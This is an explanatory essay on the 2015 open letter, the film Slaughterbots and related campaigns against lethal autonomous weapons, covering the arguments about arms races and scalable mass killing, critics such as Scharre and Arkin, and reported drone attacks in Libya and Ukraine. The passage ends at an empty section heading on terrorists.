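# AI researchers' campaigns against autonomous weapons: the 2015 open letter, the film Slaughterbots and the 2018 pledge

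## Autonomous weapons and the 2015 open letter

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Between 2015 and 2018, a group of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ran three campaigns against such weapons: an open letter calling for a ban, a short film called *Slaughterbots* about swarms of tiny armed drones, and a pledge not to help build the weapons. Three people led the effort. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Toby Walsh is a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark also leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. FLI hosted the letter, paid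 for the film and organised the pledge.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) opens by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", where "engage" is the military word for attack. It gives the example of armed quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. The definition depends on who or what picks the target, not on how well the weapon steers itself. It therefore excludes cruise missiles, which fly themselves towards a target that a person has chosen, and remotely piloted drones, whose human operators make every targeting decision.

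Russell has worked hard to dispel the suggestion that an "autonomous" weapon has a will of its own. His 2022 account of the campaign, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares the weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but the program calculates its own moves, and the game soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon is independent in the same limited way. It picks its target from what its camera registers after launch, which is information the person who launched it did not have. This does not require consciousness or malice. Russell had reason to stress the point. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he recalled a very senior US defence official assuring him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films, although nobody in the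 campaign had said they would.

The definition is harder to apply to borderline cases, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre discussed in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017). Armies and navies have used homing torpedoes and missiles since the Second World War. These correct their own course, but a human has already chosen what they should destroy, so they fall outside the definition. Defensive systems on ships, vehicles and bases, which more than 30 countries had by 2017, are harder to classify. Because no human reacts fast enough to stop an incoming missile, these systems can find and shoot at targets on their own while a person supervises. Read literally, the letter's opening sentence covers them. Russell excludes them because a system that shoots down missiles is autonomous but not lethal, since its targets are not people.

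### How the letter came about

Russell became involved in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him asking for his support for a new campaign to ban "killer robots". He sat on the organisation's Northern California committee and had also spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Human Rights Watch worried that a robot might kill by accident, for example by mistaking a child with a toy gun for a fighter, and would have no compassion to restrain it. As Russell recalled in Issues in Science and Technology, he replied that his own profession might first adopt a rule for itself, close to what the 2018 pledge would ask: "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

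The new campaign became the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. By its own count, it had grown to over 250 organisations in more than 70 countries by 2024. It campaigned mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

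In April 2015 Russell addressed a CCW meeting in Geneva as an AI expert. He doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest instead. He argued that cheap weapons that need no human supervisor could become weapons of mass destruction, an idea that *Slaughterbots* later dramatized. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the speech, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspected that they wanted to keep their military lead over anyone else who might develop such weapons.

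He and his allies concluded that they needed more than presentations. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015), and he and Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. (FLI's web page for the letter carries the date 9 February 2016, which has nothing to do with its release.)

### The argument for a ban

The signatories spent little time on most of the existing debate. They acknowledged in one sentence that autonomous weapons might save the lives of their owner's soldiers, and that this might make it easier to go to war. Then they turned to what they called the key question, whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one.

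They argued first that autonomous weapons would be feasible, practically if not legally, within "years, not decades". This was sooner than the arms-control community had forecast. Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners had spoken of 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" for some scenarios. Russell sided with the roboticists because the parts already existed. Self-driving cars could track people and vehicles, and game-playing programs could make tactical decisions. An army can also accept a higher failure rate than a car maker could.

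The signatories then warned that if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable". They did not say why, but the motive that Russell attributed to the Americans and British in Geneva would explain it. A state that expects its rivals to acquire these weapons does not want to be without them.

The open letter warned that an arms race would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or scarce materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The signatories expected the weapons to then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators who want to control their own populations, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They therefore called for a ban to prevent the race from starting.

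The letter's argument does not depend on the weapons making mistakes. A weapon that never confused a civilian with a soldier would be even more useful to a dictator. By contrast, the case Human Rights Watch had made to Russell in 2013 focused on accidental targeting, and he later called that focus a strategic mistake.

The letter's passage about terrorists is its least well-supported part, and some of the letter's supporters did not rely on it. Mark Gubrud, a signatory who taught at the University of North Carolina, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the main danger was the great powers' arsenals, and dismissed the threat from small actors. Russell told Crowder that anyone with only a few dozen drones might as well pilot them by hand, since autonomy becomes useful only with tens of thousands. These doubts are reasonably consistent with the letter's warning if terrorists get such weapons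 mainly through states that mass-produce them. In that case, a ban on state production would prevent much of the terrorist threat.

Another argument for a ban does not depend on terrorists or on the weapons being cheap. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) develop the point about the threshold for war that the signatories had mentioned only briefly. They argue that when machines replace soldiers, leaders face fewer political consequences for waging an offensive war. This makes small conflicts between well-matched opponents more likely, and small conflicts can escalate.

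### The chemists' precedent and the exact demand

The signatories compared AI with chemistry and biology, where few scientists want to make weapons and both professions have largely backed the treaties that prohibit them. Most AI researchers, they wrote, did not want to build AI weapons either. They added that most AI researchers also did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building such weapons and provoke a public backlash against AI.

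The comparison has some historical support. In 1966 American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass killing. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that such weapons would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969. Russell drew the parallel in Issues in Science and Technology because the argument about cheapness is the same and the US government had once accepted it. The comparison also extends to chemical weapons, which are easy to make but are kept out of mass production by a treaty, partly because chemical companies have to check who is buying. Russell conceded that the biological treaty has no such requirement.

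A critic who had refused to sign, writing in The Conversation, thought the letter's point about tarnishing the field was bad history. Alan Turing did his wartime computing at Bletchley Park for signals intelligence, so if military work tarnishes a field, "AI was born tarnished". The critic wanted researchers to work on the ethics of battlefield machines instead of withdrawing. The historical point is fair, but it hardly weakens the case for a ban, which rests on the arms race and not on researchers' reputations.

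The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They did not define "offensive" or "meaningful". Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the vagueness about autonomy was deliberate, because diplomats would need room to bargain at the end of any negotiation.

The word "offensive" exempts ship defences and anti-missile systems from the ban. The critic in The Conversation suspected a political calculation, since NATO members, Israel, Japan and others had spent billions on such systems and would never vote to outlaw them. But whether a weapon is offensive is a different question from Russell's test of whether it kills people. South Korea had sentry guns on its border with the North that could, in automatic mode, track and shoot a person without anyone's approval. These guns are defensive in any ordinary sense, but they are also lethal, and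 both Russell and Walsh cited them as an example of machines that kill by themselves. It is unclear whether their own ban would have covered the guns.

"Meaningful human control" leaves open how much control is enough. A person might approve each shot, supervise the machine and be able to stop it, or only set the criteria before launch. The phrase still caught on among diplomats. Scharre noted that some governments preferred other wordings, such as "appropriate human judgment", and he thought they resisted the phrase partly because campaigners kept treating it as another name for a ban.

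Signing the letter committed people only to supporting the ban. Russell said a person could sign it and still work on AI weapons without contradiction, for instance to defend a country against an unprovoked AI attack by a larger enemy.

### Who signed

Published signature counts for the letter differ because the list stayed open for years. Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people at the release. A later copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. Synced's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons & Info-Wars* (2017) gives 3,105 researchers, and Russell (2022) gives 4,667, with nearly 27,000 others. The highest figure, 34,378 signatures of all kinds, comes from the Future of Life Institute's own page. Researchers made up roughly one signatory in seven throughout, so the largest totals are better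 evidence of public support than of opinion in the field.

Most press attention went to Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but other signatories matter more to the letter's claim to speak for a profession. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), they include 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with 21 of his laboratory's staff.

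### Early objections

Within days Evan Ackerman, a technology journalist, published a reply in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes it at length. Ackerman thought nobody could prevent armed robots from existing, so it was better to make them ethical. Soldiers follow rules about when they may fire, based on such things as whether the target has a weapon and is pointing it at them, and he thought robots could use sensors to check these conditions. If a self-driving car were even 5 per cent safer than a human driver, he argued, people would be better off letting it drive, and if armed robots could reduce casualties in the same way, there might be a duty to develop them.

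The roboticist Ronald Arkin had developed this idea more fully in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He argued that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, revenge and frustration, which robots don't feel, and that a robot can hold its fire when unsure of a target because it need not protect itself. Arkin admitted that the technical problems were profound, including how to recognise a fighter who is out of action. He did not rule out an eventual ban, but preferred a moratorium until research had shown whether the humanitarian benefit was real.

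The signatory who answered Ackerman in Gizmodo pointed out that the proposed ban covered only weapons beyond meaningful human control, but then turned to machines of greater than human intelligence, which Ackerman's piece was not really about. Russell's later answer in Issues in Science and Technology is better. He argues that the claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians assumes armies will use them much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even though each strike is more accurate. The argument Ackerman and Arkin made was about harm per attack, so even if Arkin is right about the robots, it doesn't address the signatories' worry about the number of attacks and who would carry them out.

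Other critics doubted that a ban could work. Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". Russell, Tegmark and Walsh wrote a joint response, and Tegmark (2015) thanked Wallace in *Wallace defends AI weapons* for making the disagreement public.

Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, made four objections, and Walsh answered each in The Conversation. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) argued that no robot kills without human involvement, because people program it and commanders decide to use it. Walsh called this false and cited the Korean sentry gun. But they hardly disagreed about the machines, because Galliott accepted that a weapon might need no oversight while in use. His argument was about who bears responsibility.

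Galliott also said that such weapons already existed, citing the Australian Navy's automatic anti-missile guns. Walsh replied that those guns were defensive, and that existing weapons can still be banned, since states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines after banning them. Walsh also rejected the charge that the signatories were really afraid of sentient robots, correctly pointing out that the letter contains nothing about sentience.

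Galliott also claimed that UN bans are "virtually useless" because bad actors ignore them. Walsh replied that the bans on biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space had succeeded. He conceded that states had breached or failed to ratify the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but argued that stigma had still limited the use of these weapons. The landmine ban, one of these partial successes, is probably the closest precedent for banning a weapon that is cheap and easy to mass-produce. This record suggests that a ban might make autonomous weapons rarer and more shameful without eliminating them. Walsh also complained that Galliott never said where an unrestrained arms race would end.

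The organisers meanwhile lobbied governments directly, and Russell led a delegation of scientists to the White House. The 94 states at the April 2016 CCW meeting in Geneva agreed to recommend a formal group of government experts, and by the end of that year 19 states had called for a pre-emptive ban, as Communications of the ACM recorded. Russell was coming to think that the public and many officials still pictured the Terminator when they heard "autonomous weapon", and that someone would have to show them what he meant.

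## The film Slaughterbots and its argument about mass killing

*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a film of just under eight minutes in which swarms of micro-drones, small enough to hold in the hand, hunt down and kill chosen people. Russell wanted a film because he thought the campaign was failing to get its idea across to the public, to journalists, and to the officers and diplomats who make decisions. His example was the defence official who had assured him there was no risk of Skynet. He told Crowder that if someone that senior had missed the point, probably everyone else had too.

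Russell explained in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the *Terminator* comparison did harm by making autonomous weapons look like science fiction and by suggesting that the danger was a machine becoming conscious and hating people. An official who knew that machines were not about to become conscious could therefore conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

### Making the film

Russell wrote a one-page outline and then happened to meet people from the film and effects company Space Digital. The company wrote the script, which kept little of his outline, and came up with the idea of an executive's sales presentation. FLI then paid for the production. Every drone in the film is computer-generated, including the one that sits in the executive's hand.

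The team picked the title from 10 or 15 candidates. They had been calling the weapons "drones", which upset American officials, who did not want the treaty talks to cover their remotely piloted aircraft.

### What the film shows

The film opens like a technology company's product launch. The head of a fictional firm, StratoEnergetics, demonstrates a micro-drone on stage that recognises a face and destroys a mannequin. The Next Web's *This fictional video about AI-powered weapons* quotes his pitch, in which he complains that people "get emotional, disobey orders, aim high" and proposes to let the weapons decide. Arkin had presented the robot's lack of emotion as a protection for civilians. The executive promotes the same quality for the opposite reason, because a machine will never miss on purpose, as a soldier who aims high does.

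In a scene recounted in Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet*, he then shows a bomber releasing $25 million worth of micro-drones over a city, enough to kill half its people, and adds, "The bad half." The customer only has to describe the enemy, and a profile on the screen lists age, sex, fitness, uniform and ethnicity.

The other storyline follows attacks that nobody can trace. Micro-drones kill the senators on one side of the US Senate and more than 8,000 students at universities around the world, according to ChannelNews' *AI Experts Make A Movie, In Bid To Stop New Killer drones*. DW's *Should 'killer robots' be banned?* (2018) explains that the students had all shared the same critical video and that the swarm identified them from social media. Russell then appears as himself and tells viewers that the film combines and miniaturises technology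 that already exists, and that the window to act "is closing fast".

### The argument about scale

A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) can kill very large numbers of people, and the term usually refers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Russell told Crowder he wanted to show that autonomous weapons become WMD automatically, "because you can launch as many as you want". He had already published the reasoning before the film, and it has four steps:

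1. An autonomous weapon needs no operator of its own after launch.
2. A few people can therefore launch any number of weapons at once.
3. The weapons are cheap enough to buy in very large numbers, and enough of them reach their targets.
4. So the only limit on the harm a small group can do is the number of weapons it can buy.

Russell calls such a weapon "scalable". In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) wrote that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting a million soldiers takes more or less a whole state. A million autonomous weapons, he argued, need only a few people to acquire and program them. He later compared this with Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because it can buy more computers.

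If each piloted drone needs one pilot, and a team of five can launch any number of autonomous weapons, then an attack with 1,000 piloted drones takes 1,000 pilots, while an attack with 1,000 autonomous weapons takes only five people.

| Weapons launched together | People needed if piloted | People needed if autonomous | Autonomous weapons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
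| 100,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 20,000 |

Assuming a team of five favors Russell's argument, since people would have to move and prepare 100,000 weapons. But even if each person could prepare only 1,000, the attack would take 100 people instead of 100,000 pilots. A hundred pilots could not match it by flying the drones in turn. Even if each flew a new drone every half-hour, day and night, they would need about three weeks to get through all 100,000, and their targets would flee before then.

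Russell thinks that someone with a few dozen drones gains little from autonomy, since with ten weapons it reduces the number of people needed by only five. He therefore looks to a treaty mainly to prevent much larger attacks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), a podcast interview, he conceded that no ban could stop people from making such weapons by the tens. He expected terrorists to do so, and to kill perhaps ten times as many people as a typical truck bomb does. He also doubted that anyone could keep the software from spreading. But he thought a treaty could still prevent factory production, without which nobody could assemble a swarm large enough to wipe out a city. A buyer who wanted 100,000 weapons would go to the arms market, which has already put some 75 million Kalashnikovs into private hands,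 rather than build them in a garage.

Russell again takes the chemical weapons treaty as his model, which has prevented mass production even though Syria made and used small amounts. The parallel is imperfect because factories already make small drones for civilian customers. The World Economic Forum (2022) therefore called for measures to stop armed groups from repurposing civilian products in very large numbers. Russell suggested that drone makers should have to check who their customers are and report large orders.

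Autonomous weapons are not necessarily cheap. A new American M1A2 tank costs around $9 million, so the executive's $25 million would buy two, and two tanks without crews would not be a weapon of mass destruction. Russell agreed, telling Breaking Defense that there were "far cheaper ways to flatten a city". By contrast, the film's price works out at $50 per death in a city of one million people. His argument is about small, mass-produced weapons, and whether anyone can build them at that price and get them past a defence is an engineering question.

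In December 2017 Russell guessed that a wartime crash programme, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, would take less than two years to produce what the film shows and would need no research breakthroughs. Scharre disagreed, calling the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017). Russell repeated his estimate in 2021, although he had still seen no demonstration of 10,000 drones fighting as a unit. The absence of such a swarm makes the estimate hard to test but does not refute it, because the estimate is about what a government could do if it tried.

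### Is a selective weapon a weapon of mass destruction?

Russell thinks swarms would be worse than nuclear weapons in some respects. A swarm could select its victims by group, such as every male aged 12 to 60 in a city or every member of a religion. It would also leave the city standing. Russell said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that a radioactive crater is of little value to anyone, whereas an intact city under the attacker's control is one of the ideal outcomes of war. The attacker might not have to kill many people, because a swarm could kill a selected few and then stay over a city the size of New York as a threat.

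He also worries that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any clear threshold. The first use of a nuclear weapon would be unmistakable, so governments can make threats and plans around it. They would find it much harder to say which swarm attack called for a response. Together, these differences remove much of what restrains the owner of a nuclear weapon.

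Such a selective weapon less obviously belongs in the same category as a nuclear bomb. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, cites a United Nations definition from the 1940s that covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Under this definition, only the amount of destruction matters, not how selective the weapon is.

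Kallenborn adds his own test for WMD, which is that they cannot spare civilians. Wind carries gas into the wrong streets, and infections spread. He argues that fully autonomous swarms can't spare civilians either, because they cannot reliably tell a farmer holding a rake from a soldier holding a rifle. Russell also calls swarms WMD, but for what seems to be the opposite reason, since he fears they will be too good at telling targets apart.

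I think both can be right, because they are talking about different abilities.

A machine may be good at picking out men of a certain age but unable to distinguish fighters from civilians, or wounded fighters who are out of the battle from those still in it. A swarm programmed to kill every male between 12 and 60 would be highly selective, but most of its victims would be civilians.

The comparison is weaker on scale. Kallenborn accepts that swarms are unlikely to match the largest nuclear weapons, and he ranks them with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and possibly the smallest nuclear ones. Russell has met a lot of resistance to the WMD label from people who reserve it for the established types. But campaigners have a practical reason to want it. As Kallenborn points out, the United States, Russia and China have joined the main treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons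 but stayed out of the landmine treaty. If they came to regard swarms as WMD, they might join a ban.

### Why Russell stopped arguing about accidents

In *Slaughterbots*, the weapons work as intended and the attackers mean to kill every victim. This sets the film apart from much of the earlier case for a ban. Peter Asaro defended the open letter in 2015 in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He began with the concern that software might not distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether force was proportionate, and added that there would be nobody to hold responsible for the results. Russell's *Robots in war* raised similar doubts about compliance with the laws of war before turning to scale.

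He came to see this emphasis as a strategic mistake. Recognition software keeps improving, so an objection based on its errors gets weaker. Governments can also reply, as the American and British delegations did at the CCW, that more accurate weapons would reduce the risk to civilians.

Kallenborn argued on the podcast that errors still matter in a large swarm. If 1 per cent of 10,000 drones chose wrongly, they would pick 100 wrong targets, and drones that share information could pass one drone's mistake to all the others.

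### The precedent of 1969

Russell's appeal to national self-interest drew on Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. In his account, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took up the biologists' argument and warned that such weapons would spread quickly and eventually kill American civilians. White House officials had told Russell that the United States would never use autonomous weapons for mass killing. He thought this naive, because weapons made by the million spread beyond the army that ordered them.

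The history partly supports him. Nixon ended a programme that had finally come to fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Scientists also had some influence. Kissinger consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard colleague who had encouraged over 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

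But the National Security Council also overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary, and few armies would say that about autonomous weapons. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) summarises a case study that attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors, so the security argument may not have been enough by itself. Russell acknowledges that the biological weapons treaty had no system of verification and that the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing it. He accepts that a treaty nobody can verify might not be in America's interest.

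### Reception and sequel

*AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reported that Russell presented the film in Geneva in November 2017, at an event the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during the CCW meeting. That same week, India's disarmament ambassador, Amandeep Gill, expressed the misunderstanding Russell wanted to correct. Gill announced that the robots were not taking over the world and that humans were still in charge, according to Digital Trends' *‘Slaughterbots’ video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I.*

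The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and insisted that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Many of Russell's AI colleagues made the opposite mistake and took the executive's presentation for a real one. Russell thought their reaction reflected the state of the technology. It is weak evidence because the drones were computer images, but it suggests that people in the field saw nothing obviously impossible in them.

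The film had more than 2.5 million views on YouTube by August 2018. FLI later claimed over 70 million, a figure that presumably includes other platforms. CNN (2017) called it perhaps "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017" and described a "sensationalistic turn" in a campaign that had relied on letters in academic language. The same people who had written of "armed quadcopters" in the 2015 letter were now warning of "slaughterbots". In The Conversation's *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, academics disagreed about the change of tone. One contributor feared that over-dramatic films would cause panic, while another, the campaigner Steve Wright, welcomed a wake-up call. The film did achieve one of Russell's aims, as picture editors gradually began to illustrate stories about autonomous weapons with stills from *Slaughterbots* instead of Terminators.

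FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference. It depicts a world in which any group that wants to attack a particular person or population can use these weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) also made a clearer demand than the 2015 letter. Following the International Committee of the Red Cross, FLI called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. That wording drops the letter's word "offensive" and would cover a sentry gun that shoots people on its own, a case the letter had left in doubt.

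## Paul Scharre's criticism, the reply and the evidence since

The best-known criticism of *Slaughterbots* came from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2009 to 2012 he led the Pentagon working group behind the US military's first policy on autonomy in weapons, and by 2017 he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He published his criticism in IEEE Spectrum in December 2017, about six weeks after the film came out. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) reproduces the opening, in which he says the film works well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

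Scharre accepted that the technology existed. He objected to four other things that he thought the film took for granted, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
- There is no effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

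He thought these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

Russell, Tegmark and two FLI colleagues, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they thought it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. Scharre answered in February in an article that appears in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He opened by observing that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen. He attributed the disagreement as much to politics and institutions' reactions to technology as to engineering.

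### Feasibility

Others who assessed the film's technology at the time mostly agreed that it was within reach. In December 2017 The Economist compared the film's drones with those in two American military research programmes. It found that drones could not yet coordinate as they do in the film, but thought the idea might seem "a lot less fictional" by 2022. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre for drones and robotics tested whether such a small weapon could kill, and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

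In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017), Nicholas Weaver took a position between Russell's and Scharre's. Weaver was a computer security researcher in Berkeley who also ran a small company developing cheap autonomous drones. He estimated that with a budget of $10 million he could get the manufacturing cost down to about $200 per drone. Even if every drone killed someone, that is four times the film's implied price of $50 per death, but it is still cheap. Weaver therefore took the threat as seriously as Russell did, but he thought the weapons were inevitable and wanted governments to research defences.

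### Mass production by governments

Governments now buy small attack drones in enormous numbers. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, attributes 80 per cent of casualties in the war in Ukraine to drone strikes. But people still pilot most of the small attack drones there, and software takes over only for the last part of the flight, if at all. These drones are not autonomous weapons as the open letter defines them, or scalable in Russell's sense.

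Scharre made a similar point in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that the tens of thousands of drones on the Ukrainian front were mostly remotely controlled and did not really cooperate, and he expected true swarms to arrive over the next several decades. Russell's argument about scale could hold even without swarms, because it depends only on drones not needing pilots. Ten thousand drones that each hunted alone would be a clumsier force than a swarm, but they would still meet that condition.

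Choussat argues that armies keep human pilots mainly because targets are hard to choose on a battlefield. A drone there has to recognise its own side's troops, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. Someone who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately could ignore all of this. Choussat concludes that drones for mass killing need no new technology, because existing parts only have to be integrated. If he is right, the slow progress of autonomy at the front is poor evidence that such weapons are far off, because armies are working on a harder problem.

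There have been several reports of attacks without a pilot, and they vary a lot in quality.

The earliest evidence comes from Libya. A 2021 UN report said that Turkish-made Kargu drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters the year before. Russell, in Issues in Science and Technology, reads this as an autonomous attack. But he added the word "autonomously" to the phrase he quotes, and "remotely engaged" could equally describe a drone with a pilot. Longreads points out that it is difficult to prove that no human was involved at any point.

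Three later reports come from Ukraine:

- In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Scharre discussed the claim in Foreign Affairs (2024) and noted that nobody had independently verified it.
- In June 2026 a claim surfaced that ten Ukrainian drones had cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar and killed some of them, in a test in mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the source is a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and its official position is that it does not field such weapons.
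- On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others. They believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

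The Zaporizhzhia case is the strongest of these because it rests on physical evidence, although the investigators belong to one side in the war. The word "autonomous" also needs care in reports from Ukraine. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", and that AI improved certain functions of the drones but did not make them fully autonomous.

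So far, Russell has been closer on timing. The Russian ambassador told him in 2017 that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away, and Russia appears to have used one within nine years. Scharre has been right about purpose, since no government has been shown to have built micro-drones for killing civilians en masse. But he has become more worried about this. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), he accepted as "very valid" the concern that dictators could turn autonomous weapons on their own people. Security forces sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, he said, and such weapons could remove that check. By 2024 he was writing in *Foreign Affairs* that a state with little regard for civilians could use "massive hordes" of such weapons to kill thousands at a time.

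### Defences

Scharre was most dismissive of the film's claim that people cannot defend themselves. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones. He thought something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones, with several layers of defence in case attackers broke through the first.

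Both armies and civilians in Ukraine now depend on nets much like the chicken wire that sounded flippant in 2017. The nets cover miles of Ukrainian roads, and Tu.no's report includes a photograph of a piloted Russian drone caught in one. Jamming has been even more important. These defences and ordinary failures stop many drones, and Choussat estimates that 75 per cent of some types never reach their targets.

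Drones are still worth using at that failure rate because they are so cheap. If three drones in four fail, an attacker has to buy four times as many, which would raise the film's $25 million order to $100 million. Many governments could afford that. A defence would have to stop 99 drones in every 100 to raise the price to $2.5 billion. Scharre is right that countermeasures exist and work, but a defence that works most of the time may not be enough against a cheap weapon.

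Jamming, the countermeasure that has done most to stop piloted drones, is also a main reason for building autonomous ones. It works by breaking the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that makes its decisions on board has no such link, as Weaver pointed out in 2017. (Jamming can still disrupt satellite navigation if the drone relies on it.) An army that keeps losing drones to jammers therefore has a strong reason to stop using pilots. War on the Rocks describes this pressure in Ukraine, and Scharre acknowledged it in Foreign Affairs, adding that operators on the ground are themselves targets.

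The pressure toward autonomy seems to be growing. Fuchs (2026), in *KI am Schlachtfeld*, reported in November that both sides' drones increasingly fly with the help of AI. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions completely.

Defenders are also automating their weapons. The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian interceptor drone, the Octopus, designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to civilian deaths. Russell's exemption for anti-missile systems covers the Octopus because its targets are machines.

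A city is much harder to protect than a road or a base, and Weaver saw this as the neglected problem. The Pentagon's research agency was looking for ways to protect a military convoy from swarms, but police cannot fire bullets or lasers over a crowded street. They also cannot afford million-dollar systems or keep secret equipment in the back of a patrol car. He wanted civilian agencies to fund many small projects on defences that were cheap and would at worst injure a bystander. Nearly nine years later, Choussat described much the same gap. Nets and interceptors can work locally, but it is hard to cover a whole residential area with them, and someone has to install them before the attack. Nobody has tried any defence against an attack like the one in the film, so Scharre, who is confident, and Choussat, who is pessimistic, are both extrapolating from a different kind of war.

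### Terrorists and large attacks

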